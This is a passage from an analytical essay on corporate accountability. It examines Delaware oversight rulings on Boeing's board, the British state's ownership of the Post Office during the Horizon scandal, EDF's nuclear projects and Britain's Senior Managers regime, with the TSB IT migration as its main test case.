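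These changes were tested on 5 January 2024, when an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle removed four bolts and opened the plug to reach the rivets. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back, and they closed the plug without an inspection or any record of the removal.

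Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge. By then she had joined the Delaware Supreme Court, but she returned to her old court to decide it. She dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

The board she described had changed a great deal. Directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and it was supposed to hear of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable. It received reports on defects, debris left inside aircraft and the programme for employees to raise concerns. The committee met within a day of the door plug blowing out.

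The shareholders used this mass of reporting against the directors, filling 95 pages with extracts from presentations and arguing that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn agreed with the defence that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and called the reports yellow flags at most. She thought the shareholders' argument would punish the directors for "doing what Caremark requires them to do".

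Under her reasoning, a claim that directors ignored a warning can succeed only if the warning reached them, suggested that the company was breaking the law or heading for a disaster, and resembled what later went wrong. Reports about lost tools and debris did not count, because neither had caused the blowout.

Zurn also separated legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they may decide how much risk to accept in running a factory. She treated the inexperienced workforce and the faulty parts from suppliers largely as business risks. The shareholders argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. She deferred to the directors on this too, and noted that Boeing had delayed its targets several times when problems arose.

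The distinction between business risk and legal risk is hard to apply to a product that can kill people. The blowout began with faulty rivets from Spirit, and nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The board had heard about both underlying problems, defective work from Spirit and the loss of experienced staff. An aircraft that leaves the factory without its bolts is also likely to break FAA rules, so a business risk can become a legal one within a single shift.

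Recordkeeping is the most uncomfortable part of the case. Some employees were certifying production steps incorrectly, and in 2023 managers told the board's Audit Committee that the rate had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The board also learned that the FAA had opened formal compliance actions. The shareholders alleged that some of these concerned the removal of parts, the kind of record missing for the door plug, but they did not show that the board knew what the actions were about. Zurn found no bad faith, because managers were analysing causes, retraining staff and keeping the directors informed. A demanding board would have asked what the actions were about and why two years of corrective plans had changed so little, but Delaware law does not make directors liable for failing to ask.

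The reforms got information to the board, but Boeing still delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. One accident is not enough to tell whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer overall, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. However, the FAA's audit after the blowout identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, some at Spirit, and the National Transportation Safety Board found "systemic nonconformance issues" in production. These findings suggest that better reporting to the board had not yet done enough to fix production problems.

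### What the duty leaves out

In 2021 Zurn acknowledged that the main victims of the 737 MAX crashes were the dead and their families, but the suit before her concerned "another set of victims", Boeing and its shareholders. The families cannot sue directors for breaching the duty of oversight, and none of the $237.5 million was for them. Their compensation came from other sources, including $444.5 million that Boeing agreed to pay them in a 2025 settlement with the Department of Justice.

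Breach of this duty requires proof of bad faith, so many serious failures do not qualify. Zurn repeated in 2026 that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. A board can misread its reports, accept weak assurances and choose the wrong remedy without breaching the duty, as long as it honestly tried. This lets directors take risks without fearing for their savings, but it gives the public little protection from well-meaning directors who do the job poorly.

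Successful suits are rare, although lawyers disagree about the trend. After the 2021 ruling, Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, worried that these claims were becoming "easier and easier" to bring, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. The blog itself thought that two air disasters in five months had made Boeing's board look unusually bad. Yim, Cohen and colleagues write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the 2026 decision appears to narrow directors' liability. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who defended Boeing's directors, take a similar view in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stressing that courts will not second-guess judgements made in good faith.

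The two Boeing rulings are consistent, because the shareholders in 2021 had records of a board that barely discussed safety, and in 2026 they had records of one that discussed it constantly. A company can therefore protect its directors with fairly little effort, by having a safety committee, a regular agenda item and a slide describing what management is doing about each problem. These measures are worth having, and Blue Bell might have caught its listeria sooner with them. But they are evidence that the directors were paying attention, which is much easier to prove than that the product was safe.

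Shareholders can also sue under federal securities law if a company misleads investors about safety. ch-aviation's *Court drops suit against Boeing execs over B737-9 incident* reports that such claims over the door plug survived an attempt to dismiss them in Virginia, but that a federal appeals court recently stopped investors in separate litigation from suing Boeing as a class. Because these suits concern what Boeing told investors, they offer nothing to passengers.

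## When the state is the owner

A state owner is a government that holds all or a controlling part of a firm's shares, usually acting through a ministry or a shareholding agency. Unlike ordinary investors, such as the pension funds that sued Boeing's directors, it makes the law, pays subsidies and answers to a parliament, so it has more power than other shareholders and more reasons to use it. Some governments create companies to provide a service, and others take control of existing ones after a disaster, as Japan's did with TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

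According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), ministers may interfere in a state-owned company for political reasons, which blurs who is responsible for what, or pay so little attention that managers run it to suit themselves. Managers may also face less market pressure than in a private company, since a takeover or bankruptcy is less likely. The chain of accountability is also long, running from managers through the board, the shareholding agency, the ministry, the government and the legislature to the citizens on whose behalf the state owns the company.

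### Powers and the arm's-length model

A government that owns a company outright can usually appoint and dismiss its directors, set its objectives, approve its budget and demand information. In some companies it can also issue a direction, an order the board must follow. UK Government Investments (UKGI), which looks after many of the British state's shareholdings, distinguishes formal "hard" powers from the softer influence that comes with owning every share. For example, a chair who wants to be reappointed will take a minister's informal requests seriously.

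Under the arm's-length model, ministers set a company's strategy and leave its operations to the board. Britain has run the Post Office in roughly this way since 1969. The Department for Business and Trade, which acts as the Post Office's shareholder, defended the model in its closing statement to the public inquiry. It argued that ministers seldom have commercial experience and may be tempted to make decisions for party advantage. Good managers are harder to recruit if they expect a minister to second-guess them. Ministers also have limited time. The government's website lists 423 agencies and other public bodies, and about a hundred ministers share responsibility for them on top of their other work.

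Company law gives ministers another reason to avoid instructing directors. If directors habitually follow a minister's instructions, the minister may become a "shadow director", with a director's duties and personal liability but without the insurance that directors normally have.

It is hard to decide what counts as operational. A dispute over missing cash in one village post office is plainly the company's business. If several hundred such disputes end in criminal convictions, the owner should want to know why, but it may never notice how many there are unless someone looks into individual cases.

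### What the OECD expects of a state owner

The OECD asks for a "clear separation" between the state's role as owner and its other roles that may affect the company's market, particularly regulation and policy-making. Its stated aim is fair competition, since a government might otherwise write the rules to favour its own company.

Separating ownership from inspection matters for safety too. If a ministry owns a railway and also inspects the track, it pays for every repair it orders out of its own budget. No outsider can tell whether it passed a stretch of line because the track was sound or because money was short.

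The guidelines also tell governments to give their companies "full operational autonomy" and to respect the board's independence, typically communicating with it through the chair. But they also call for the state to be an "informed and active owner" that votes its shares, takes part in choosing directors, sets limits on risk and has a reporting system for monitoring the company. An owner can do both if it stays well informed about the company but rarely gives it orders. In practice, officials who have promised not to interfere may also feel that they should not ask for information.

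The OECD's non-binding guidelines recommend that politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions stay off its board. Under the guidelines, civil servants may join if the state nominates them on merit and applies conflict-of-interest rules to them, and they then have the same legal responsibilities as every other director.

### How the British state owned the Post Office

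Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, made it look as if money was missing from branches. Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that about 1,000 people were victims of wrongful prosecutions and convictions between 1999 and 2015. The government owned the Post Office throughout this period.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has not yet published his conclusions on who was at fault. The 162-page first volume of his report, published in July 2025, deals with the harm to branch managers and the attempts to compensate them, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*. It does include one early finding about blame, that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have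 known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the company "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate.

In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish the other five volumes together and was still "some months away" from finishing. The law requires him to warn anyone he is likely to criticise, and he may soften or drop a criticism after reading the reply. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the volumes had not appeared by the end of November 2026.

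UKGI and the department have given the inquiry long accounts of their own roles. Both expect criticism, and Williams may reject their arguments.

In 2003 the government set up the Shareholder Executive, a unit of civil servants and private-sector recruits, partly because auditors and MPs had complained that departments lacked the commercial skills to look after companies. It had fewer than ten staff in 2004. UKGI, a company owned by the Treasury, took over its work in 2016 and now has about 150 people overseeing 25 organisations.

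Until 2012 the Post Office belonged to Royal Mail Group, and the government had no seat on either board. Officials relied on regular meetings with managers, who disliked what they saw as interference. When the Post Office became a separate company that April, the government insisted on a shareholder-nominated director, despite the Post Office's reluctance. The owner puts forward this board member to bring its perspective and report back. The department describes the role as its "eyes and ears on the board", but the director had only one vote among many.

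Susannah Storey, the first official to represent the government on the Post Office board, faced restrictions on sharing board papers with her colleagues at the Shareholder Executive, and other people briefed ministers. Richard Callard, who replaced her in 2014, also led the government team that dealt with the Post Office, so he could share papers and brief ministers himself.

Callard's team also handled government policy on the Post Office, a combination of roles that the OECD guidelines now advise against. UKGI noted in internal reviews that this departed from its preferred practice, but creating a separate policy team was up to the department, which began doing so only in 2018. So the same officials worked on the company's subsidy and its programme of branch changes while deciding how hard to press it about Horizon. A finding that the accounts of 11,500 branches were unreliable would have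 disrupted both. UKGI denies that any of its staff knowingly hid a defect or a wrongful conviction, and nobody put such an allegation to its witnesses, but officials can press a company less hard than they should without hiding anything.

### Where the information stopped

The new Post Office board first heard about the complaints in May 2012, after members of Parliament had taken them up. The chair and the chief executive had agreed to hire Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm, without consulting the full board. According to UK Government Investments, managers presented the investigation as a way to get independent assurance about a system they had full confidence in.

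For about a year the directors heard that Second Sight had found no evidence of a fault. They asked for a written update for their May 2013 meeting but did not get one. On 1 July, managers told them that Second Sight would publish an interim report in a week and that it would criticise the company. The managers also described two errors in Horizon as a "red herring".

The report alarmed the directors, who demanded quick action. Dawson and Steward, the inquiry's governance experts, observed that the board was at first concerned with how managers had handled the process rather than with Second Sight's findings. UKGI accepts that this was true in the first days, but says the board soon turned to the underlying dispute. Within weeks the company had plans for a mediation scheme for branch managers and for outside lawyers to review past prosecutions.

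Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm conducting that review, warned in July 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. UKGI says that neither the board nor the Shareholder Executive received Clarke's advice, or later advice from Brian Altman, the senior barrister who oversaw the review. Nobody told them that the company had relied on tainted evidence, only that the review had found nothing worrying.

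The directors received other information that had little effect. In 2014 they commissioned the accounting firm Deloitte to examine Horizon because they wanted their own view of it. They received its reports by email that April and June, after Callard had joined the board as the government's nominee. The reports referred to possible remote access, meaning that someone outside a branch might be able to alter its accounts. This threatened the basis of many prosecutions, since a court could hardly be sure that a branch manager had caused a shortfall if other people could change the figures. UKGI now calls the reports a significant missed opportunity for the board to order a deeper investigation.

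Ministers were even further from the evidence. When MPs or branch managers wrote to them, the Shareholder Executive asked the Post Office about the complaint. The Post Office firmly denied that anything was wrong, and officials passed this on in their advice to the minister. The company was in effect answering complaints about itself in replies signed by a minister, and this could have continued indefinitely.

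One minister did try to break it. Baroness Neville-Rolfe took over responsibility for the Post Office in May 2015, and by August she had decided to ask Tim Parker, its incoming chair, to take a fresh look. Parker hired Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, who raised significant concerns in a report in February 2016. Parker did not give the report to the minister, the board or the Shareholder Executive. He sent Neville-Rolfe a letter the next month that summarised it in reassuring terms. (He told the inquiry that he had followed legal advice to keep the report confidential.)

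The OECD recommends that a state owner talk to the board through its chair, as Neville-Rolfe did. This is sensible for routine business because it stops officials from bypassing the board. It was a poor choice for an investigation of the company, because the chair's duty to protect the company could conflict with the minister's need to know. She could have commissioned Swift directly and asked him to address the report to her.

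A group of branch managers sued the Post Office in 2016. For the next two years, the Post Office's general counsel regularly updated the government director, and the updates gave no cause for concern. Cooper took over as government director in 2018 and pressed for the company's confidential legal advice. The Post Office worried that its opponents would get to see the advice if it was shared too widely, and did not agree to a procedure for sharing it until June 2018.

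After reading the advice, Cooper began to doubt parts of the Post Office's case. He also worried that the company had no plan for losing, and helped arrange a meeting in October between its executives and the minister, but the meeting changed very little. In November Cooper asked whether the civil case might affect past criminal convictions. UKGI says nobody seems to have seen the connection before. The Post Office lost the first major judgment in March 2019.

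### Trust at every level

UKGI argues that corporate governance failed first among the executives. They have a duty to tell the board and the owner about serious risks, and in its view this reporting was "wholly absent" from 2012 onwards. The board then asked too few questions. An owner that depends on both for information has a very hard job, but UKGI says this is no excuse and apologises for having been "at times too trusting".

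Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had also been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. If everyone was relying on the people below them, several layers of oversight gave no more protection than one, as was the case with GM's committees.

By focusing on the executives, UKGI also understates how much was public. Second Sight published its findings in 2013, MPs debated the mediation scheme in December 2014, and the BBC broadcast a *Panorama* programme on Horizon in August 2015. Officials could have seen, without a leaked legal opinion, that many unconnected people were telling the same story. They preferred the company's detailed rebuttals, and UKGI concedes that they were too ready to dismiss what branch managers told them.

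In fairness to the officials, an investigation was nearly always under way. Second Sight and the mediation scheme came first, then Parker's review, then the litigation, alongside the Criminal Cases Review Commission's separate inquiry into convictions. It always seemed reasonable to wait for the next result, but this meant that for years the state, as owner, never had to decide whether it believed the company.

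The department places more of the blame on how officials applied the arm's-length model. It says people at the Shareholder Executive and UKGI often treated the line between strategy and operations as "inflexible dogma" and drafted ministers' letters accordingly. In May 2010, for example, the postal affairs minister, Ed Davey, declined to meet Alan Bates, who led the branch managers' campaign, citing the Post Office's independence from government. Davey met him that October. Other ministers intervened when they saw a need, which several witnesses called "the arm shortening".

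The owners also disagree about whether they had enough power. The department says it lacked "hard and immediate levers" at the time, most obviously in 2019 when the Post Office considered asking the judge in the branch managers' case to step down. UKGI says ministers have the powers they need "should they be willing to use them". Both can be right, because ministers gained the right to direct the board only in 2020. But before then the department had some power to appoint directors and could dismiss them as a last resort. Dismissing them would have been a drastic way to change a company's legal tactics but not to obtain Swift's report, for which a firm request might have been enough.

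Outside critics have concentrated on the shareholder-nominated director. In October 2024 the Institute of Directors, a British professional body, published a paper that called the scandal "a failure of governance" and suggested that the government consider giving up its board seat for a more distant stewardship role. The Department for Business and Trade acknowledges concerns about a "two-hatted" director, who owes a legal duty to the company but is also supposed to keep ministers informed. Those two roles can easily conflict when the company is deciding how to fight a lawsuit over its own misconduct.

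Some witnesses proposed a non-voting observer, or a senior civil servant from the department instead of a UKGI specialist. UKGI doubts that either would have made much difference to the main failure, which was that nobody grasped how bad Horizon was. This seems right. An observer would have received the same reassuring papers as Storey and Callard, and the company might have found it easier to send an observer out of the room. The evidence better supports changing what the government's representative can see. After reading the legal advice, Cooper asked better questions than his predecessors had, though he had only months left to act on it.

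### Flamanville 3

The French state held about 85 percent of the electricity company EDF for much of the 2010s and has owned all of it since 2023. In December 2007 EDF started building a new type of nuclear reactor, the EPR, at Flamanville in Normandy. It expected to spend €3.3 billion and to open the plant in 2012. The reactor, Flamanville 3, first supplied electricity to the grid in December 2024.

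Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, investigated the project in 2019 at the request of EDF's chief executive. By then the estimated cost had reached €12.4 billion, more than three times the original figure even after adjusting for inflation. Folz called the project a failure for EDF. He reported that the first estimate was unrealistic and that construction had begun before much of the design was finished. France had also lost skills because its companies had not started a reactor for about 15 years.

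Folz found that responsibility for the project was unclear. In a large construction project, one organisation normally acts as the client, which sets the budget and holds the builders to it, and another manages the engineering. EDF did both jobs without properly separating them, and for years nobody had full authority over the project. When one organisation does both jobs, the people who report rising costs are also the people whose work is over budget, and the board has no independent client to ask.

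In a January 2025 report, the Cour des comptes, the French audit court, put the total cost at €23.7 billion. That figure is in 2023 prices and includes financing costs, which the original €3.3 billion did not. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the overrun, and Folz's comparison is fairer.

The state had representatives on EDF's board throughout this period. EDF publicly raised its cost estimate for Flamanville to €8.5 billion in 2012 and €10.5 billion in 2015, so the state had many occasions to ask who was in charge of the project.

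### The Hinkley Point C vote

In 2016 EDF's board had to decide whether to build two more EPRs, at Hinkley Point in the west of England. They would cost £18 billion, a third of which would come from CGN, a Chinese state-owned company. The British government had guaranteed a price for the electricity for 35 years, but EDF and CGN would bear any construction overruns. No EPR had yet produced electricity.

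Thomas Piquemal, EDF's finance director, resigned that March. He told a French parliamentary committee in May that he could not support staking so much of EDF's capital on a reactor that nobody had shown to work. As finance director, he could advise against the project but had no authority to stop it. His resignation made his objection public, but it also removed the project's most senior opponent from the company before the vote.

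The French government wanted the project to go ahead, and Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, backed it publicly. A large order abroad would keep the French nuclear industry busy and its engineers in practice, and it would strengthen relations with Britain. In April the government promised €3 billion of a €4 billion increase in EDF's capital. This eased the immediate worry about money but did not make the reactors easier to build.

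The board approved Hinkley Point C on 28 July by ten votes to seven. Employee representatives, who held six of the 18 seats, opposed the decision, so at least one other director must have voted against it. Gérard Magnin, a director whom the state had proposed, resigned that day because he thought the project too risky. The British government then surprised EDF by announcing a review, and gave its approval in September.

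The disagreement was much more open than those at GM or the Post Office. The board was told of the risks, so the directors could hardly claim ignorance later. Several people made personal sacrifices to object, and the vote showed which directors had made the decision. By January 2024 EDF expected to spend between £31 billion and £35 billion in 2015 prices, with the first reactor starting in 2029 at the earliest.

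A reasonable gamble can still fail, so the overrun does not prove that the directors acted carelessly in 2016. Who was responsible for the decision is less clear. Ten directors formally made it, but the controlling shareholder had announced what it wanted and offered money to make it possible. The directors answer for the result if they were judging only what was good for EDF. If they were carrying out French industrial policy, ministers should answer for it, and the private investors who then held about 15 percent of the shares had reason to complain. The OECD says that where public policy objectives may materially affect a company's performance, its other shareholders should have adequate information about those objectives.

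France had followed some of the OECD's advice about structure. Its nuclear safety regulator was independent, and a specialised agency, whose head sat on EDF's board, managed the state's shareholdings. Ministers' industrial aims still influenced the decision, because a government can pursue such aims even when its offices are separate.

### How close the owner should be

The British government asked the Post Office too few questions, while the French government had already decided what it wanted from EDF. It would be hasty to conclude from Horizon that ministers should control state companies much more tightly, or from Hinkley that they should leave boards alone.

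The first argument for closer government control is that the state has to bear the consequences of the company's failures anyway. Taxpayers are paying much of the compensation for Horizon, and the department told the inquiry that it was "ultimately responsible and accountable" for the Post Office. Ministers also hear from people who cannot reach the board. A branch manager could write to an MP, who could question a minister. This route was slow and unreliable, but it brought the complaints to the government years before the Post Office admitted anything.

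But ministers who take over operational decisions bring their own interests with them, as the French government did. They would need to understand reactor engineering or accounting software well enough to overrule specialists, and they have little time to learn. Directors who followed a minister's wishes could also say the decision was not really theirs, while the minister could reply that the board had approved it.

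Much of this argument rests on confusing getting information with giving orders. A state owner can leave the running of a company to its board and still insist on seeing an important legal opinion in full. It can also commission its own expert to report to the minister and the board at the same time, so that neither has to rely on an executive's or chair's summary of the findings. This would have been worth doing at the Post Office even if ministers had then left every decision to the directors. It would take up staff time, and UKGI has only about six people, counting all its staff, for each organisation it oversees. Managers who know that the owner will read a report may also be more careful about what they ask for in writing.

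Ministers who want to change a company's decision could be required to do so by a published written direction, which would make the minister the decision owner. Such a rule would help in a case like the Post Office's legal strategy, where the question was whether to overrule the board. It would have done less at EDF, where the French government did not have to order approval of Hinkley Point C because the directors already knew what it wanted. A useful rule would therefore have to cover preferences as well as orders, and require the government to publish, before the directors vote, what it has asked the board for and what it has offered in return.

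## Naming one manager for each responsibility: the British banking rules

Since March 2016, British banks have had to decide in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and to tell their regulators in writing. Britain later extended these rules, called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, to insurers and most other financial firms. They address the problem Valukas had at GM, where he could not find out who had closed an investigation. The failure of the bank HBOS strongly influenced Parliament's decision to adopt the rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

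### HBOS and the one man punished

HBOS, which owned the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, lost so much money on reckless lending that Lloyds had to rescue it in 2008. A parliamentary commission on banking standards later put primary responsibility on the chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two successive chief executives, Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby, according to UK Parliament's *An accident waiting to happen*. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, took action only against Peter Cummings, who ran the division that lent to companies. It fined him £500,000 and banned him from working in the City, The Independent reported.

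The commission thought that senior bankers were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that replaced the old one, described the problem as individuals who claimed ignorance or "hid behind collective decision-making". Mondaq's *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks* adds that complicated structures and heavy delegation had led the regulator to treat cases against senior people as "too difficult".

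Shared responsibility only partly explains this outcome, because the regulator had barely tried to hold the bank's top leaders to account. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the regulator's work, found in 2015 that it should have investigated more widely, according to A&O Shearman's *Final Report on the Enforcement Actions Following the Failure of HBOS Published* (2015). The regulators looked again in 2016, but the FCA explained that, because of time limits, they could by then seek only bans. They closed the new investigations without taking action, as FX News Group's *FCA to take no further action regarding former HBOS managers* reports. The HBOS case therefore does not prove that shared responsibility made its leaders impossible to punish, though it does suggest why a regulator with limited staff would pursue the man who ran one division rather than the three who had led the whole bank.

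The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended in 2013 that banks assign their most important responsibilities to specific senior people. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* supported the idea and quoted the commission's reasoning that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". Senior people could still delegate tasks but would remain answerable for them.

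### How the regime works

The oldest part of the rules requires a bank to get its regulators' permission before it appoints someone to a senior post such as chief executive or finance director. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are safe and sound, and the FCA oversees how they behave towards customers and markets. Regulators already approved senior bankers before 2016, but each approval now comes with a written list of what the person is accountable for.

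The regulators publish a set of "prescribed responsibilities", such as overseeing the whistleblowing policy, and a bank must assign each one to a senior manager. A further category of approval covers the most senior person in charge of any other area, such as computer systems.

Each senior manager has a "statement of responsibilities", which the bank sends to the regulators. The bank also keeps a "management responsibilities map" of the whole firm, which shows how the individual jobs fit together and who reports to whom. The statements make it harder for managers to deny that something was their responsibility, and the map helps the bank and its regulators notice when a responsibility has been given to nobody. If the boiler maker in the earlier example had drawn such a map, it would have had to name someone responsible for gas safety or leave an obvious gap.

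Below the senior managers, the certification part of the regime covers staff who could do significant harm to the bank or its customers. The bank, not the regulator, checks every year that they are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to almost everyone except ancillary staff.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can also act against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who took those steps is not liable just because the bank broke a rule.

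The commission wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that after a breach a senior manager would have to show that they had acted properly. Lawyers objected, and CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether this approach was compatible with the presumption of innocence if criminal proceedings ran alongside. Parliament legislated for the reversal but dropped it in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. German company law, by contrast, puts that burden on the manager.

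Parliament also made it a crime for senior managers to recklessly cause their bank to fail. They can go to prison for up to seven years, a minister told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Debate* (2016). The offence does not apply if the bank survives, even if it treated its customers badly.

### TSB moves its customers

The best test of the regime so far is TSB's move to a new computer system. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's systems, as it was entitled to do until 2024. When the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, it expected to save money by moving TSB's customers to a version of its own software. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's computing subsidiary, to build and run the new platform. SABIS had no experience of managing British subcontractors, and the job involved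 85 subcontractors in all.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) criticised TSB for planning "right-to-left", which means setting the end date first and then fitting the work in before it. By September 2017 TSB could see that it would not be ready to migrate that November, as first planned. It publicly announced a new date, the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. That plan soon slipped too. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned executives that migrating in April would squeeze the testing, which meant departing from three of the 15 principles TSB had adopted to keep the migration safe.

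Going back after the launch would be practically impossible. On 10 April the board gave Lloyds formal notice, and so gave up its fallback of having another supplier run a copy of the Lloyds system. On 18 April it considered a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. In the memorandum, each senior executive certified that their department was ready, and the risk and internal audit teams gave their opinions. Some of the reviews behind those opinions were narrow or already out of date, but the PRA saw no sign that anyone had discussed these limits with the board at the time. The board delegated the final go-ahead to a sub-committee, which delegated the launch to a group of executives.

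The directors also did not know about a shortcut in the testing. The platform ran in two data centres at once so that customers could still bank if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but in the last weeks SABIS proposed testing only one. TSB's computing department agreed informally, outside the committee that was supposed to decide such things, and kept no record. It told nobody more senior because it saw the matter as purely technical. The engineer who approved GM's ignition switch was also dealing with what looked like a technical detail, with far less money at stake.

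TSB moved the customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many people could not get into their accounts. Some of the failures online and in the mobile app happened because the two data centres had been set up inconsistently. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Fitzsimons (2022), in *TSB hit with £48m fine over operational failings*, puts the redress paid to customers at £32.7 million. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the bank's total cost at £366 million. In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling.

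The board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May and published the result. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* quotes the firm's conclusion that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready. The firm thought the directors had asked some good questions but had not challenged the executives enough. TSB (2019) replied that the evidence had pointed to readiness. The directors had heard about nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, as well as a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and outside experts had called the programme's governance rigorous.

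This defence is fair for the data centres, since nobody told the directors what had not been tested. It is weaker for the timetable, because the directors knew the first plan had failed and could have asked what made the second one more realistic.

### What the chief information officer did wrong

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities gave him the job of designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt service. The regulator could therefore start from written records of who was in charge and did not have to rely on people's memories of meetings.

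The PRA judged that Abarca acted unreasonably in relying on a supplier's assurance without checking it. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to him that a few tests were still to come, but that it expected them to raise no concern. SABIS had asked its four most important suppliers for confirmations only the day before. Three had replied by then, the fourth replied on 10 April, and all but one of the replies mentioned unfinished tests or tasks.

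On 17 April Abarca certified to the board that SABIS was prepared. His statement repeated the supplier's expectation that it "will have performed its obligations" and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach the supplier's letter, and it was not in the board's papers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out why this fell short. The letter was partly a statement of good intentions. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, yet he did not ask for an updated letter in the days before the board met. He had not found out whether SABIS had examined its own suppliers' answers or merely collected them. He had also failed to make sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after problems with services that moved early, such as cash machines and the mobile app. Faults in the build that testing had missed, such as configuration errors, caused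 some of those problems, which made them a fairly specific warning of what happened in April.

The PRA concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. He could have met the standard without preventing the outage. If he had obtained a factual account of which tests were complete, questioned it and presented it to the directors, the case against him would have been much weaker, even if they had still gone ahead and the platform had still failed.

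The PRA set the fine at 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30 percent because he settled. That left £81,620, or between five and six weeks of his gross pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The case against him did not cover the decision not to test the two data centres together. In the notice to the bank, the PRA attributes that decision to TSB's "IT business function" and names no one. The former chief executive said that the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). So the public knows who should have checked the supplier, but not who agreed to skip the joint test. A statement of responsibilities shows which area of the business a person is responsible for, not what anyone decided. The PRA told banks that their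 senior managers must also document highly technical decisions, so that others can review the reasons later.

### Australia and the United States

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025, also requires firms to name a senior person for each area. It puts more weight on pay. A firm must generally hold back at least 40 percent of a senior manager's bonus for at least four years, and must cut the bonus if the manager breaches his or her duties under the regime. (British banks also defer bonuses, but under separate pay rules.)

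Deferring pay lets a firm penalise someone without having to recover money it has already paid out. It works best when problems come to light quickly. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after the migration, by which time a four-year deferral might well have run out. TSB would have known enough to act much sooner, but the penalty would then have depended on the board's willingness to cut the pay of a colleague whose plan it had approved.

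The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a personal certification of each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements can face up to 20 years in prison.

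The certificate covers what a company tells investors. A carmaker's chief executive could truthfully certify the accounts while the cars had a dangerous switch. Executives also commonly ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates first, so an executive's certificate may rely on others that nobody has tested. Abarca's statement to the TSB board had the same weakness, since it relied on a letter from SABIS, which relied on letters from its suppliers.

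### Evidence that it changes behaviour

The PRA's evaluation of the regime, published in December 2020, drew on interviews and a survey of firms. Most respondents said the regime had improved how senior people behaved. Managers plausibly ask more questions about an area once their name is on it. But the PRA was asking firms it supervises about rules it enforces, and managers are poor judges of whether they have become more careful. There is also no comparison group of similar British banks without the regime, and bank regulation changed in many other ways after 2008.

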